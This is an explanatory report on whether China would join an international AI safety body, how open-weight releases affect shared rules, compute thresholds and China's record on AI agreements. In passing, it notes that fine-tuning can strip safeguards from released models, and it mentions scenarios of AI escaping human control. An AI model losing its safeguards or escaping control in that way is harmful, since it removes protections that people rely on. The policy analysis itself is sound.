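# China, an international AI safety body and open-weight models

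## What an AI safety body could do, and what releasing model weights means

An international AI safety body is a standing organisation or network through which states study, test or limit the dangers of advanced AI. Researchers have proposed many versions. On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on member states to set up a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*). China matters to any such plan for two reasons. First, China and the United States lead in building the technology, so a body that lacked either country would miss much of the development it was set up to monitor. Second, most of the leading Chinese developers publish the weights of their models (the numbers a model learns in training), so anyone can download and run them. Rules that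 work when a company keeps a model on its own servers may not work once thousands of people have copies.

### The jobs of an international body, from lightest to heaviest

Some of the jobs proposed for an international AI safety body would require much more of member states than others. Pooling science would require the least, followed by reporting incidents, agreeing on test methods, setting limits on training or release, and verifying that everyone keeps to the limits. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) includes an early list of most of these jobs, and later proposals added incident reporting.

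Pooling science means that experts from many countries agree on what the evidence shows. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated advisers to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. Because the advisers give technical feedback and do not endorse any policy, many governments can take part, but none has to change anything as a result. Pooling science may still be a necessary first step. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews work by the researchers Pouget and Dennis, who consider shared scientific understanding a precondition for progress on problems like climate change.

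Incident reporting demands more of governments, because they have to tell others about failures they might prefer to keep quiet. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, gives companies that sign it two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Few countries could supply reports to an international system today. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that only around a quarter had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The United States has no federal law that specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government (Lee and Hedlin, *Qué debe incluir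 un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, 2026), so the government would have little to pass on unless companies volunteered the information.

Agreeing on test methods matters because two laboratories can test the same model and reach opposite conclusions if they use different risk categories, benchmarks or simulated attacks. One may also measure what the model is capable of, while the other measures what a user can still get out of it with the safeguards on. The first measurement matters much more for a model whose safeguards users can remove. The World Internet Conference suggests that countries start by comparing methods and running joint tests, and only later accept each other's results. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already test frontier models, those at or near the highest capability reached so far, under voluntary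 agreements with the companies. No multilateral body has technical staff who can do the same, as Accascina (2026) complains in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*. National capacity is also limited in places. Lee and Hedlin put CAISI's annual budget at 15 million dollars, against almost 90 million for UK AISI.

A safety body starts to bind its members when it limits the release or training of models. A limit on release might require a developer to open a model in stages, depending on how dangerous its capabilities are. A limit on training applies earlier, before the model is finished. It is usually a compute threshold, which Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, define as the quantity of computing above which a violation becomes possible. The extreme case is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty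 that would prohibit large-scale training outright. Neither kind of limit affects weights that are already public.

Verification is the most demanding job because it involves outside inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten divide it into stopping monitored data centres from breaking the rules, making sure every new AI chip ends up in a monitored data centre, and finding hidden chips. The tools include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, cryptographic proof of what a training run did, and tracking of each chip from the factory onwards. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous training gets cheaper. Satellites reliably spot facilities above 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Their analysis is purely technical and doesn't cover whether any government would let the inspectors in. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026),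 a group of Chinese and Western researchers, caution in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing.

The usual model for an international AI safety body is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors work inside nuclear facilities. Accascina thinks the UN could create a similar agency for AI. Most analysts are less sure, according to the review in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). They note that the IAEA has had trouble with enforcement, and that states do not agree about AI's dangers the way they did about the bomb's after Hiroshima. Ho and colleagues expected adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be very hard, though they did not rule out that rival powers might want it for their own safety.

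Capacity building often appears on the same lists, but it is a different kind of work. It means giving training, technology and infrastructure to countries that lack them. Ho and colleagues put access to AI under the spread of technology, apart from rulemaking and enforcement, and rate its contribution to safe development only as a "maybe". A country can receive training and a data centre without anyone having tested or limited a model. Some capacity building does serve safety, such as giving a poorer country's regulator tools for testing models, which is the kind the World Internet Conference means. Access could also persuade countries to join a regime with real rules, an idea Ho and colleagues raise but label speculative. The distinction matters for China in particular because capacity building is the main business of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China launched in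 Shanghai in July 2026.

### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

Weights are the numerical parameters that determine how a model responds to its input, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

A closed model stays on its developer's computers. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines it as a system in which the user sends in text, a hidden procedure processes it, and text comes back. The procedure may include filters or several models, and the user can't tell whether it does. The developer of an open-weight model supplies the complete weights, a description of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input.

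Strictly defined, an open-source model also comes with its training code and information about its training data, under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it. Hardly any frontier model meets this definition. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that most models people call "open source" are only open-weight. For example, the business press described Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, as open-source. Much of its supporting software carries standard open-source licences, but the weights come under a more restrictive licence of Moonshot's own (Diogenes / Oratis, *Kimi K3*). Chinese policy texts are also imprecise. Their phrase "open source and openness" dates back to a 2017 national AI plan, before anyone was arguing about the weights of language models (Webster, 2026, *Will China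 Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*).

A developer cannot recall model weights after releasing them. The developer of a closed model can monitor for abuse, ban an account, fix a fault for all users at once, or shut the model down, because the model runs on the developer's machines. A downloaded copy is complete and runs without the developer. Removing the file from the original website does not remove the other copies, and a safer version protects only the people who choose to install it.

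People can also alter the copies. Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on new examples, can remove a model's safeguards, and the altered version can then spread like the original. Tse and colleagues add that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data sometimes weakens the safeguards by accident. Cost limits the misuse of the most capable open models. Webster puts the hardware for running them at full capacity in the millions of dollars, so for now well-resourced people are best placed to misuse them.

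Tse and colleagues work at Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and at Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its own weights, so this is not a case made by closed developers against their rivals. They are just as definite about the benefits of releasing weights. Outsiders can check a developer's claims, and safety researchers get the access to parameters that some of their work requires. Organisations can keep sensitive records on their own premises, and speakers of languages that big companies neglect can adapt a model themselves.

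### Mixture of experts and training compute

Most attempts to define which models a rule should cover use size or training compute, and the design of recent Chinese models makes it easy to get both wrong. In a mixture-of-experts model, much of the network consists of parallel blocks called "experts". For each token (a word or piece of a word), a small routing component selects only a few of them. Kimi K3 uses 16 of 896, Yicai Global reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. It has about 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion, or under 4%, are active for any one token. The computation needed per token depends on the active parameters, but the machine still has to hold all of the parameters in memory, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains using an older model, Mixtral.

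Engineers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic. The rule of thumb is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations each active parameter takes part in for each token. Roughly two (a multiplication and an addition) occur when the model makes its prediction, and roughly four more when the training program calculates how to correct it. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) compares this formula with a fuller count for mixture-of-experts models, and the ratio of the two stayed close to one throughout.

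DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a good worked example because DeepSeek (2026) published its size (1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active) and the amount of data it was trained on (33 trillion tokens).

6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Using the total parameters by mistake would give about 3.2 × 10²⁶, roughly 33 times too much. The European Union's guidelines use 10²³ FLOP as the mark of a general-purpose model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro is far above that on either figure. But the threshold is 10²⁶ in California's law on frontier models and in Announcement 48, the export-control proposal that China's Commerce Ministry issued in October 2026, as ChinaTalk (2026) explains. The mistaken figure is above that threshold, while the correct one is about a tenth of it. The formula leaves out the later training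 stages and the extra work of very long texts, so the true number is somewhat higher, but it would have to be about ten times higher to reach the threshold.

FLOP may not be the right measure. ChinaTalk argues that it understates mixture-of-experts models, which can store a lot of knowledge in parameters that are rarely used in computation. The total number of parameters captures that better, but a developer chooses this number when designing the model and can keep it just under the limit.

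### The two meanings of anquan

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". English speakers in AI policy mostly use "safety" for accidents, misuse and systems that escape human control, and "security" for hackers, spies and the interests of the state. It can be unclear which of these a Chinese text means. Sheehan (2026) observes in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, a commentary on the Chinese leader's July 2026 address in Shanghai, that official translators switch between the two words with little consistency. In the official English translation, AI should be "secure and controllable" in one passage and "safe, secure and controllable" in a later one.

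The word "controllable" is also ambiguous. Sheehan writes that in the 2010s it meant roughly that the state should have sovereign control over AI technology, and that explicit talk of humans losing control appeared in the early 2020s. Officials now use the word about industry as well. Other phrases that sound as if they refer to AI safety can be just as unclear. China's first technical document on "emergency response" for generative AI dealt mainly with the risks of what a model might output, and only partly with data, cybersecurity and tampering.

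At least one formula, that AI must always remain under human control, has a clear meaning. Sheehan believes it first appeared in a set of ethical norms in 2021, and Xi repeated it in Shanghai. The only safe way to interpret most other passages is to look at what they oblige somebody to do. A Chinese official who promises cooperation on AI *anquan* may mean tests for dangerous capabilities, protection against cyberattack, control of political content, or all three.

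### Who is who in Chinese AI policy

No single Chinese office could make and carry out such a promise. The ones that come up most often are these:

- The Foreign Ministry conducts the diplomacy, including the international side of the World AI Conference in Shanghai.
- The Cyberspace Administration regulates the internet and generative AI services, and is the force behind the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen.
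- The Ministry of Commerce controls exports, now including proposed controls on AI technology.
- The planning commission, or National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), steers the economy, and led the security review that undid the American company Meta's purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese roots.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology oversees research policy, and its expert committee wrote the ethical norms of 2021.
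- Shanghai's city government runs the World AI Conference, and the city hosts WAICO.

The industry ministry also has some oversight. Lee and Hedlin find no Chinese equivalent of the American testing centre, a specialised body with a mandate for AI safety. *International Agreements on AI Safety* refers instead to five institutions that together do a similar job. The offices don't always cooperate. Sheehan sees some competition between the Cyberspace Administration's conference in Wuzhen and the one in Shanghai, and thinks it affects how other ministries deal with the Shanghai event.

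## The main views on China's participation, leadership and open releases

People who follow China's AI diplomacy hold four main views on whether China would take part in an international safety body, and three on what Chinese companies' open-weight releases mean for shared rules. Chinese scholars and officials mostly say that China is willing and that the United States is the obstacle. Doubts about China's motives come mostly from analysts in the United States and Europe. Almost everyone holds more than one of the seven views, and some of the views are more similar than they sound.

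### China would join a real safety body

Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, told an audience in Paris in February 2025 that AI could beat humankind if each country confronts it alone, according to CGTN (2025), the Chinese state broadcaster. That is the core of the case for expecting China to take part:

1. China's leaders fear losing control of advanced AI.
2. No country can prevent that alone.
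3. Western governments built their safety bodies without China. Beijing did not refuse to join.
4. So China would join a serious body that gave it a full seat.

Several of China's best-connected scientists and scholars warn about loss of control over AI as plainly as anyone in the West. Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University who advises the State Council (China's cabinet), divides the dangers into misuse, loss of control and damage to society, and finds loss of control the most concerning. In a July 2026 interview translated by Pekingnology (2026), he described an AI that keeps improving itself without any engineer involved, so that nobody can know how capable it will become. He said humanity has to avoid that stage.

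Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, goes further. He signed an open call to pause giant AI experiments and has said that a superintelligence would see humans as humans see ants. Tsinghua's I-AIIG (2026) reported that both men gave the warning on Capitol Hill on 30 April 2026, at a public meeting that Senator Bernie Sanders chaired.

Fu, Xue and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), are also the public faces of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), the country's counterpart to foreign safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the association to years of effort by people like them, who already had strong government and international connections.

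The government has said some of this officially. In October 2023, the Foreign Ministry backed discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. This statement is among the main evidence in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by MIRI, an American institute that has long warned about superintelligence and that also collected Zeng's remarks. In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi spoke of preventing "loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German institute that studies China, believes this was his first known reference to that risk in AI specifically, as she wrote in DigiChina's forum of specialists, *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*.

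The claim that the West shut China out is shakier. When the international network of safety institutes met in San Francisco, individual Chinese experts joined some of the meetings, but China was not a member. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* lists explanations that observers offered in private: Chinese ministries may have been slow to set up an institute, the organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of founding an institute and then not being invited. The actual reason is unknown. The notes to Sinica's podcast *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026* (2026) describe China as "frozen out of the Paris process", but Fu spoke in Paris and CnAISDA debuted there. China-US Focus reports Fu's view that China's network is equivalent to other countries' institutes, which would mean that China already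 has a body to take up the seat.

Xue, Zeng and Yao advise China's leaders but do not make their decisions. Arcesati finds it unclear whether the leaders worry about alignment, meaning whether an AI system pursues the goals its makers intended. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of signed reports for the Asia Society, Alvin Wang Graylin writes that Chinese regulators still think mainly about information security and content, so proposals about runaway AI will probably fail. He thinks joint work against cyber, biological and chemical misuse might succeed. If he is right, China could be a willing member of a safety body that focused mainly on something other than loss of control.

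### China prefers to lead a body of its own

WAICO has 29 founding states, and no major Western democracy is among them. People who think China would rather lead than join point to it first. Their reasoning begins with what most other countries want:

1. Most states have no frontier developer, and they want access to AI more urgently than they want limits on it.
2. They had little say in the rules that Western governments wrote.
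3. China can offer them models, training and infrastructure, and gains influence and customers by doing so.
4. So China will put its main effort into an organisation that it leads and that puts development first.

Submissions to the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, give some support to the claim about what governments want. There were more than 1,500 submissions, and Graylin reports that most of the non-government groups put safety first, while governments gave priority to capacity building.

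Chinese advocates present all this as a matter of fairness. China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026) summarises an analysis by the Zhongjiao Open Source Innovation Research Institute, which describes development as a human right in the digital era and says a few rich countries must not dictate the rules. The institute says WAICO has three jobs: coordinating rules, such as how to classify the risks of large models; funding training and computing in poorer countries; and responding jointly to dangers such as deepfakes and cross-border attacks. Xi warned in Shanghai of "new historical injustice". Sheehan connects the phrase with China's national story, in which the country missed the industrial revolution and stronger powers preyed on it. A government that lacks computing power may find that danger more familiar than superintelligence.

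Officials deny that WAICO is a rival organisation. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) says every country is welcome. Xue calls it a "complete misconception" that WAICO might replace the UN in some areas. Xue says the UN has the legitimacy of its 193 members, while WAICO would turn agreed ideas into action.

Many outside analysts still see a contest. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) interprets WAICO as the result of China's years of work on an alternative architecture and its unwillingness simply to accept existing rules. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China calls it a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way of moving developing countries onto Chinese technology. Semafor's *Xi Jinping casts himself as leader of new AI world order* (2026) interprets Xi's speech as a vow to challenge American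 dominance by releasing open models. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that Beijing's offers to lead would lack traction without open models that people around the world already use.

Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, compare WAICO with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up a decade earlier to lend to developing countries before anyone else offered an alternative. They point out that a bank has to negotiate each loan, whereas anyone can already download the models. They also quote Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, who writes that countries that adopt Chinese open models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and norms that come with them. Zhang calls this strategy "using technology to carry rules".

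Some observers see the China-led WAICO as a rival to the UN, while others see it as a complement. Graylin thinks the first group is right about China's intent and the second is right about the substance, because WAICO's programme of training, computing and data closely matches a fund that the UN Secretary-General has proposed. Veronika Blablová and other contributors to a forum at CEIAS, a Central European institute, also differ in their views of WAICO. One passage treats Serbia's membership as a wake-up call for Europe. Another suggests that it may be wrong to start by seeing WAICO mainly as a norm-setting body, since governance is only one of its pillars. Thome (2026), in *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*, cautions that little is known about the organisation so far.

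### China would sign but not be bound

Sceptics grant that China will sign agreements. They doubt that it would accept any agreement that cost it something:

1. Beijing puts sovereignty first, and that rules out foreign inspectors in its data centres.
2. It is in a race with the United States and will not accept limits that lose it ground.
3. Declarations, dialogues and training programmes are cheap, and they earn goodwill and perhaps relief from sanctions.
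4. So China will sign what is cheap and avoid or ignore what binds.

A cruder version is common in Washington. In *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, Concordia AI founder Tse complains that many people in American policy and technology circles say China doesn't care about AI safety, so America needn't either. Tse calls that logic flawed. It would also be weak even if Beijing didn't care at all, because an accident in an American laboratory would be just as dangerous.

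Graylin sets out a more careful version, without fully accepting it. In this version, Beijing would give up little with each of its offers but wants Washington to give up a lot in return. The most frequent request he heard in Shanghai was for the United States to take Chinese firms off its sanctions and export-control lists, which would give China real capability in exchange for goodwill. Beijing's safety agenda centres on controlling information, so an agreement on "safety" could make censorship look respectable. WAICO makes Chinese standard-setting look multilateral. And if China restricts exports of its own models, it will be doing what it condemns others for.

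China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative supports the sovereignty premise, since SESEC notes that respect for national sovereignty is one of its principles. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, doubts that anyone will believe Beijing would put its promises of diversity and equality above its political preferences. For example, she finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting the language model that Taiwan is building on its own government data, traditional characters and minority languages.

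Rivalry with the United States doesn't by itself show that China would refuse a cap on training. According to Cheung and Wang, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng told investors in May 2026 that China has only 5% of America's computing power. A country that far behind might refuse a cap because it would freeze the gap. It might also welcome a high cap, which would stop the leader first and leave the follower room to catch up. Which of these applies depends on where the cap is set.

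Graylin thinks the sceptics are right about Beijing's motive but draw the wrong conclusion from it. He would judge an arrangement by whether it improves on having none and lets each side check something it cannot check now. He cites the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed while expecting to remain adversaries. A shared vocabulary for incidents or a set of tests that both sides recognise would meet his standard, but these are among the less demanding tasks of a safety body. A sceptic can accept all of them and still predict that China would reject a training limit enforced by inspectors.

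### The main obstacle is Washington

1. No safety body can do much without both the United States and China.
2. Washington treats China's progress in AI as a threat and tries to hold it back.
3. A government on the receiving end of that policy cannot trust an offer of cooperation from the same source.
4. So the first thing that has to change is American policy.

Fu made this argument in the same Paris speech, saying that American efforts to blockade Chinese technology had "poisoned the atmosphere" and that few people saw much promise in cooperation between the two countries. In an article that month, *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (Fu, 2025), she accused some countries of trying to shut down the platforms on which scientists work together. Xue is more resigned. He sees little reason to expect more of the United States at present, and he thinks this makes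 Chinese leadership more important. A commentary from Fudan University objects to using security as an all-purpose reason for restricting civilian AI, open-source models and scientific exchange.

The fullest statement comes from Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security centre at Tsinghua. In May 2026, *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao, 2026) described an American shift from governing innovation to strategic competition. In September, she objected in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) that Washington says it wants to discuss shared dangers while it keeps adding sanctions and export controls. Experts from both countries already discuss many of the technical questions in unofficial meetings, so she thinks the main obstacles are political. She also suggests that governments avoid imposing new sanctions just before a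 round of talks.

Xiao also partly blames Beijing. She writes that it had not published a clear agenda for the renewed dialogue, which left the Americans to propose many of the topics. China's official line is friendlier than Fu's. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said in May 2026 that the two leading AI powers need to work together, as Zhu (2026) reported in China Daily.

Some analysts at American institutions agree with part of this. The Chinese contacts Graylin met were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. His more fundamental worry is that Washington has neither the officials to carry out a technical arrangement with China nor a political coalition to sustain it. Kristy Loke, who contributed to the same set of reports, thinks America is losing on cost, access and influence because it concentrates on containment.

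Several Chinese developers also told Graylin that chip controls make AI less safe, because a laboratory short of computing power is more likely to test less thoroughly. That may be true, but companies that want more chips have a reason to say it either way. The argument also works only if they would spend extra computing power on safety tests, and Graylin found that they generally treat safety as a matter of complying with rules.

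### Open release is a public good that prevents monopoly

The official Chinese case for open weights is about who has power over whom:

1. Every country will come to depend on AI.
2. The owner of a closed model can raise the price, see the user's data or cut off the service.
3. Published weights take that power away from the owner.
4. So open release is a public good, and governments should encourage it.

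In Shanghai, Xi asked the world to "encourage open source", which Sheehan considers a restatement of long-standing policy. The Zhongjiao institute contrasts Chinese models, which it says come without geopolitical conditions, with American open releases, which it sees as tools for locking users in. Gu Lingyun, a scholar at Peking University, has called open weights digital infrastructure with implications for sovereignty. Drawing on an article by Zhang and a co-author, Cheung and Wang explain the thinking behind such views as follows. A ministry or bank that relies on a foreign closed model sends its data abroad, can't inspect the system and may lose access at any time. A domestic closed model solves the first two problems, but only holding the weights solves all three.

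A Chinese journalist told Xue about an Ethiopian delegate who valued Chinese AI because it could handle Amharic, a language with more than 100 million users. Xue replied that countries that will never build a frontier model can still innovate in how they use one.

Some people outside China also hold this view. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter from American industry, praises open weights because customers do not depend on a single supplier. Loke expects China's commitment to openness to outlast any particular practice. She interprets it as a commitment to sharing know-how and infrastructure, of which open-weight releases are just one form.

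Critics reply that open releases also benefit China and its companies. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University, interviewed for *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence* (Zheng, 2026), believes China hopes to create overseas markets for its technology. A Lawfare analysis describes a contest over whose models everyone else will build on. Li Zixuan, a director at Zhipu (also known as Z.AI), said that Americans "just don't accept" a Chinese company's API, so a firm that wants to enter that market has to publish its models. These motives don't refute the official view, since the releases can be useful to recipients even if China and its companies profit. They do count against the claim that the releases come with no strings attached, and Zhang's phrase about carrying rules is stronger evidence against it.

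### Open release makes shared limits unenforceable

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be kept from using it. Published weights come close to meeting that definition, and the inability to keep anyone out is exactly what worries the other side:

1. A limit on a dangerous capability works only while somebody can still watch, change or withdraw access to it.
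2. Publishing the weights ends that control.
3. A release in one country reaches every country.
4. So one government that allows such releases can undo the restraint of all the others.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that neither existing regulation nor safeguards can contain the risks of an open release. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, adds that regulators will misjudge some models even when acting in good faith, because nobody has fully reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities. If a badly set threshold lets a dangerous open model through, the model soon spreads widely.

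Dario Amodei, who runs the American developer Anthropic, gives biology as his example. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, he worries that capable models could help people turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons quickly and with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. Anthropic sells closed models, so it would benefit from restrictions on open ones, but Amodei denies that this is his aim. He doesn't want a ban on open weights, and he thinks an American ban on Chinese models would fail because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses" (quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*).

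Some supporters of open release accept the second premise, as in the letter on NVIDIA's site. Gu, who values open weights for sovereignty, also worries about it. Another Chinese scholar, Huang Li, wants a negative list that would bar developers from publishing any model whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find security holes in computer systems.

Most of these people don't say that shared limits are hopeless. *Beyond the Binary* proposes opening models in tiers as the evidence of safety allows. Amodei wants safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Both proposals would apply limits before release, while they can still work. That answers the objection for future models, provided that every country with a frontier developer applies the tests, so the argument again depends on whether China would take part.

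The main reply is that most people cannot misuse the largest models because the hardware costs too much. An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that only the United States could run them at a threatening scale, and that it already has stronger models. This reply is stronger against worries about large-scale attacks than against Amodei's worry about biological attacks, because someone planning a biological attack might need only a few good answers.

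### Beijing will close its best models itself

Some observers think that the argument over Chinese open weights will soon be out of date:

1. Frontier models cost more and more to train, so companies need revenue that free copies don't bring.
2. As the models improve, releasing them becomes riskier, for China as well.
3. Beijing has the power to stop a release and has begun to discuss using it.
4. So China's most capable models will stay closed, and the question for other countries will change.

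Schaefer attributes the speculation to the first two premises. She doesn't think Beijing is ready to give up open source yet, but expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had noted that China's most influential AI standards body revised its safety framework in September 2025 in response to the global spread of open-source models.

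Cheung and Wang believe Beijing is converging on "tiered governance". The clearest scheme they cite was proposed by Chen Bing of Nankai University in May 2026, at a roundtable convened by a court under the Supreme People's Court. Developers would only have to register basic open-source technology with the regulator. Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Core technology that bears on national security would in principle stay closed. By late July the state broadcaster was explaining the idea to the general public through a commentary account. The Commerce Ministry, meanwhile, had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on their most advanced models. In October it issued its draft export controls, which Vivek Chilukuri, in a later CNAS commentary, saw as a potential shift away from open weights.

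Webster thinks Beijing has not decided whether to restrict open-weight models. He expects officials to act only when security risks that they cannot reduce in other ways outweigh the economic and reputational gains of open releases. They might act, he thinks, if a model gave attackers a real advantage against Chinese systems, or if someone demonstrated that AI can help design a pathogen. He doubts that fear of dissidents will prompt them, because the state already watches its internet closely. Since Chinese developers trail American ones, officials may also count on seeing problems in the United States first. Webster warns that waiting for Beijing to close its models may be the same sort of mistake Western scholars made when they spent decades asking when a richer China would become democratic.

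Concordia AI also disagrees with the prediction. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced its analysis of the October controls with the words "not the end of open weight". The commercial premise is uncertain too. Alibaba kept the strongest version of its Qwen 3.6 series closed, but resumed publishing weights for its top models with Qwen 3.8, while asking outside companies that host them for a share of revenue.

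If the prediction is right, other governments will face a different problem with China's newest models, which is whether Beijing would let outsiders test models that it keeps at home. Rules would be easier to enforce, but foreigners would find it harder to see what the models can do.

### Which views fit together

It is consistent to expect China both to lead WAICO and to join an international safety body, unless Beijing intends WAICO as a substitute for one. Leading WAICO also fits well with avoiding binding rules, because the country that writes a charter can leave inspections out of it.

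The main conflict is between people who expect China to join a serious body and people who expect it to sign without being bound by the rules. Even these two groups can both be right about different functions of the body. China might pool scientific research and share incident reports in good faith, but still refuse to let inspectors count its chips.

People who blame Washington may trust or distrust Beijing, and Graylin comes close to distrusting it. But a sceptic of Beijing can't accept that Washington is the *main* obstacle, because that implies that China would participate if American policy softened. The sceptic predicts that Beijing would take the concessions and change little.

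Releasing open weights has real benefits and a real loss of control, and people who accept both usually think a model's capabilities should determine whether it is released openly. Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", a phrase Chinese officials also use. Huang's negative list follows similar logic. The two would probably disagree about which capabilities should rule out open release and who should decide.

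The two debates also affect each other. If Chatham House is right that China's diplomacy gains support because its models are popular, closing the best ones would weaken its offer to the Global South. Withholding a model because tests showed it was dangerous would be strong evidence that Beijing's concern about safety is sincere, while withholding it to stop know-how from leaking abroad would better fit the sceptics' account. Arcesati could not tell in July which motive lay behind the reported restrictions.

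### The cruxes

Six questions separate these views. An answer to any of them should change what a reasonable person expects of China.

1. Do China's leaders sincerely fear losing control of AI? Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees a real change in how prominently Xi talks about safety, but can't say whether it is strategic or opportunistic. Chinese models are nearing the frontier, and a country that wants to lead has to show that it shares others' worries. Speeches can't settle this. Rules that cost Chinese companies time or money would be better evidence.

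2. Does China keep the commitments it makes? The useful cases are promises that were expensive to keep and that outsiders could check. Chinese experts ask the same thing about the United States, so a good Chinese record would remove only half of the distrust.

3. What can WAICO do? At Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, one author argues for a treaty-based WAICO with authority to harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance. An organisation like that could be the safety body itself. One that did only capacity building could not. Schaefer will believe that it is gaining traction when a broader range of countries signs on, and Graylin is watching for its first substantive work programme.

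4. Can the two powers make a deal? Xiao would begin with misuse by criminals and terrorists, and with named emergency contacts in each government. If Washington and Beijing can't manage that much, it hardly matters for the harder jobs which of them is more to blame.

5. Will Beijing restrain releases, and for what reason? A rule against exporting valuable technology and a rule against publishing dangerous models could stop the same release. Only the second gives other countries something to build a shared safety rule on.

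6. How much harm do open weights add? The comparison has to be with what an attacker could already do using older open models, closed models and ordinary tools. Webster stresses that the attacker's skill matters as well as the model. If the added harm is small, shared rules can leave most releases alone. If it is large, even one unrestrained country is a danger to all the others, and China's participation becomes much more urgent.

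## What China has signed, joined and stayed out of

Since 2023 China has endorsed most of the general statements on AI that governments have negotiated, but it remains outside the main international network that compares safety tests. This record supports scepticism about China less than it seems to, because nobody appears to have invited China in some of these cases, and the United States turned down some of the texts China supported. China's conduct under older treaties, a few of which provide for inspections, is better but still imperfect evidence.

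None of the AI texts in this table is legally binding.

| Forum | China | United States | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Joint study of risks, separate national policies |
| Seoul ministers' meeting, May 2024 | Attended, did not sign | Signed | Plan to define thresholds for severe risk |
| Network of safety institutes, from 2024 | Not a member | Member | Shared test methods |
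| UN General Assembly resolutions, 2024 | Backed both | Backed both | Recommendations on safe AI and capacity building |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | Signed | Declined | General principles |
| UN scientific panel, appointed February 2026 | Voted for | Voted against | Reports that prescribe no policy |
| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Voluntary platforms and guidelines |
| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Did not sign | Attended, did not sign | Common framework for testing, incident alerts |
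| APEC summit, November 2026 | Endorsed, as host | Endorsed | Support for further discussion |

### The four summits

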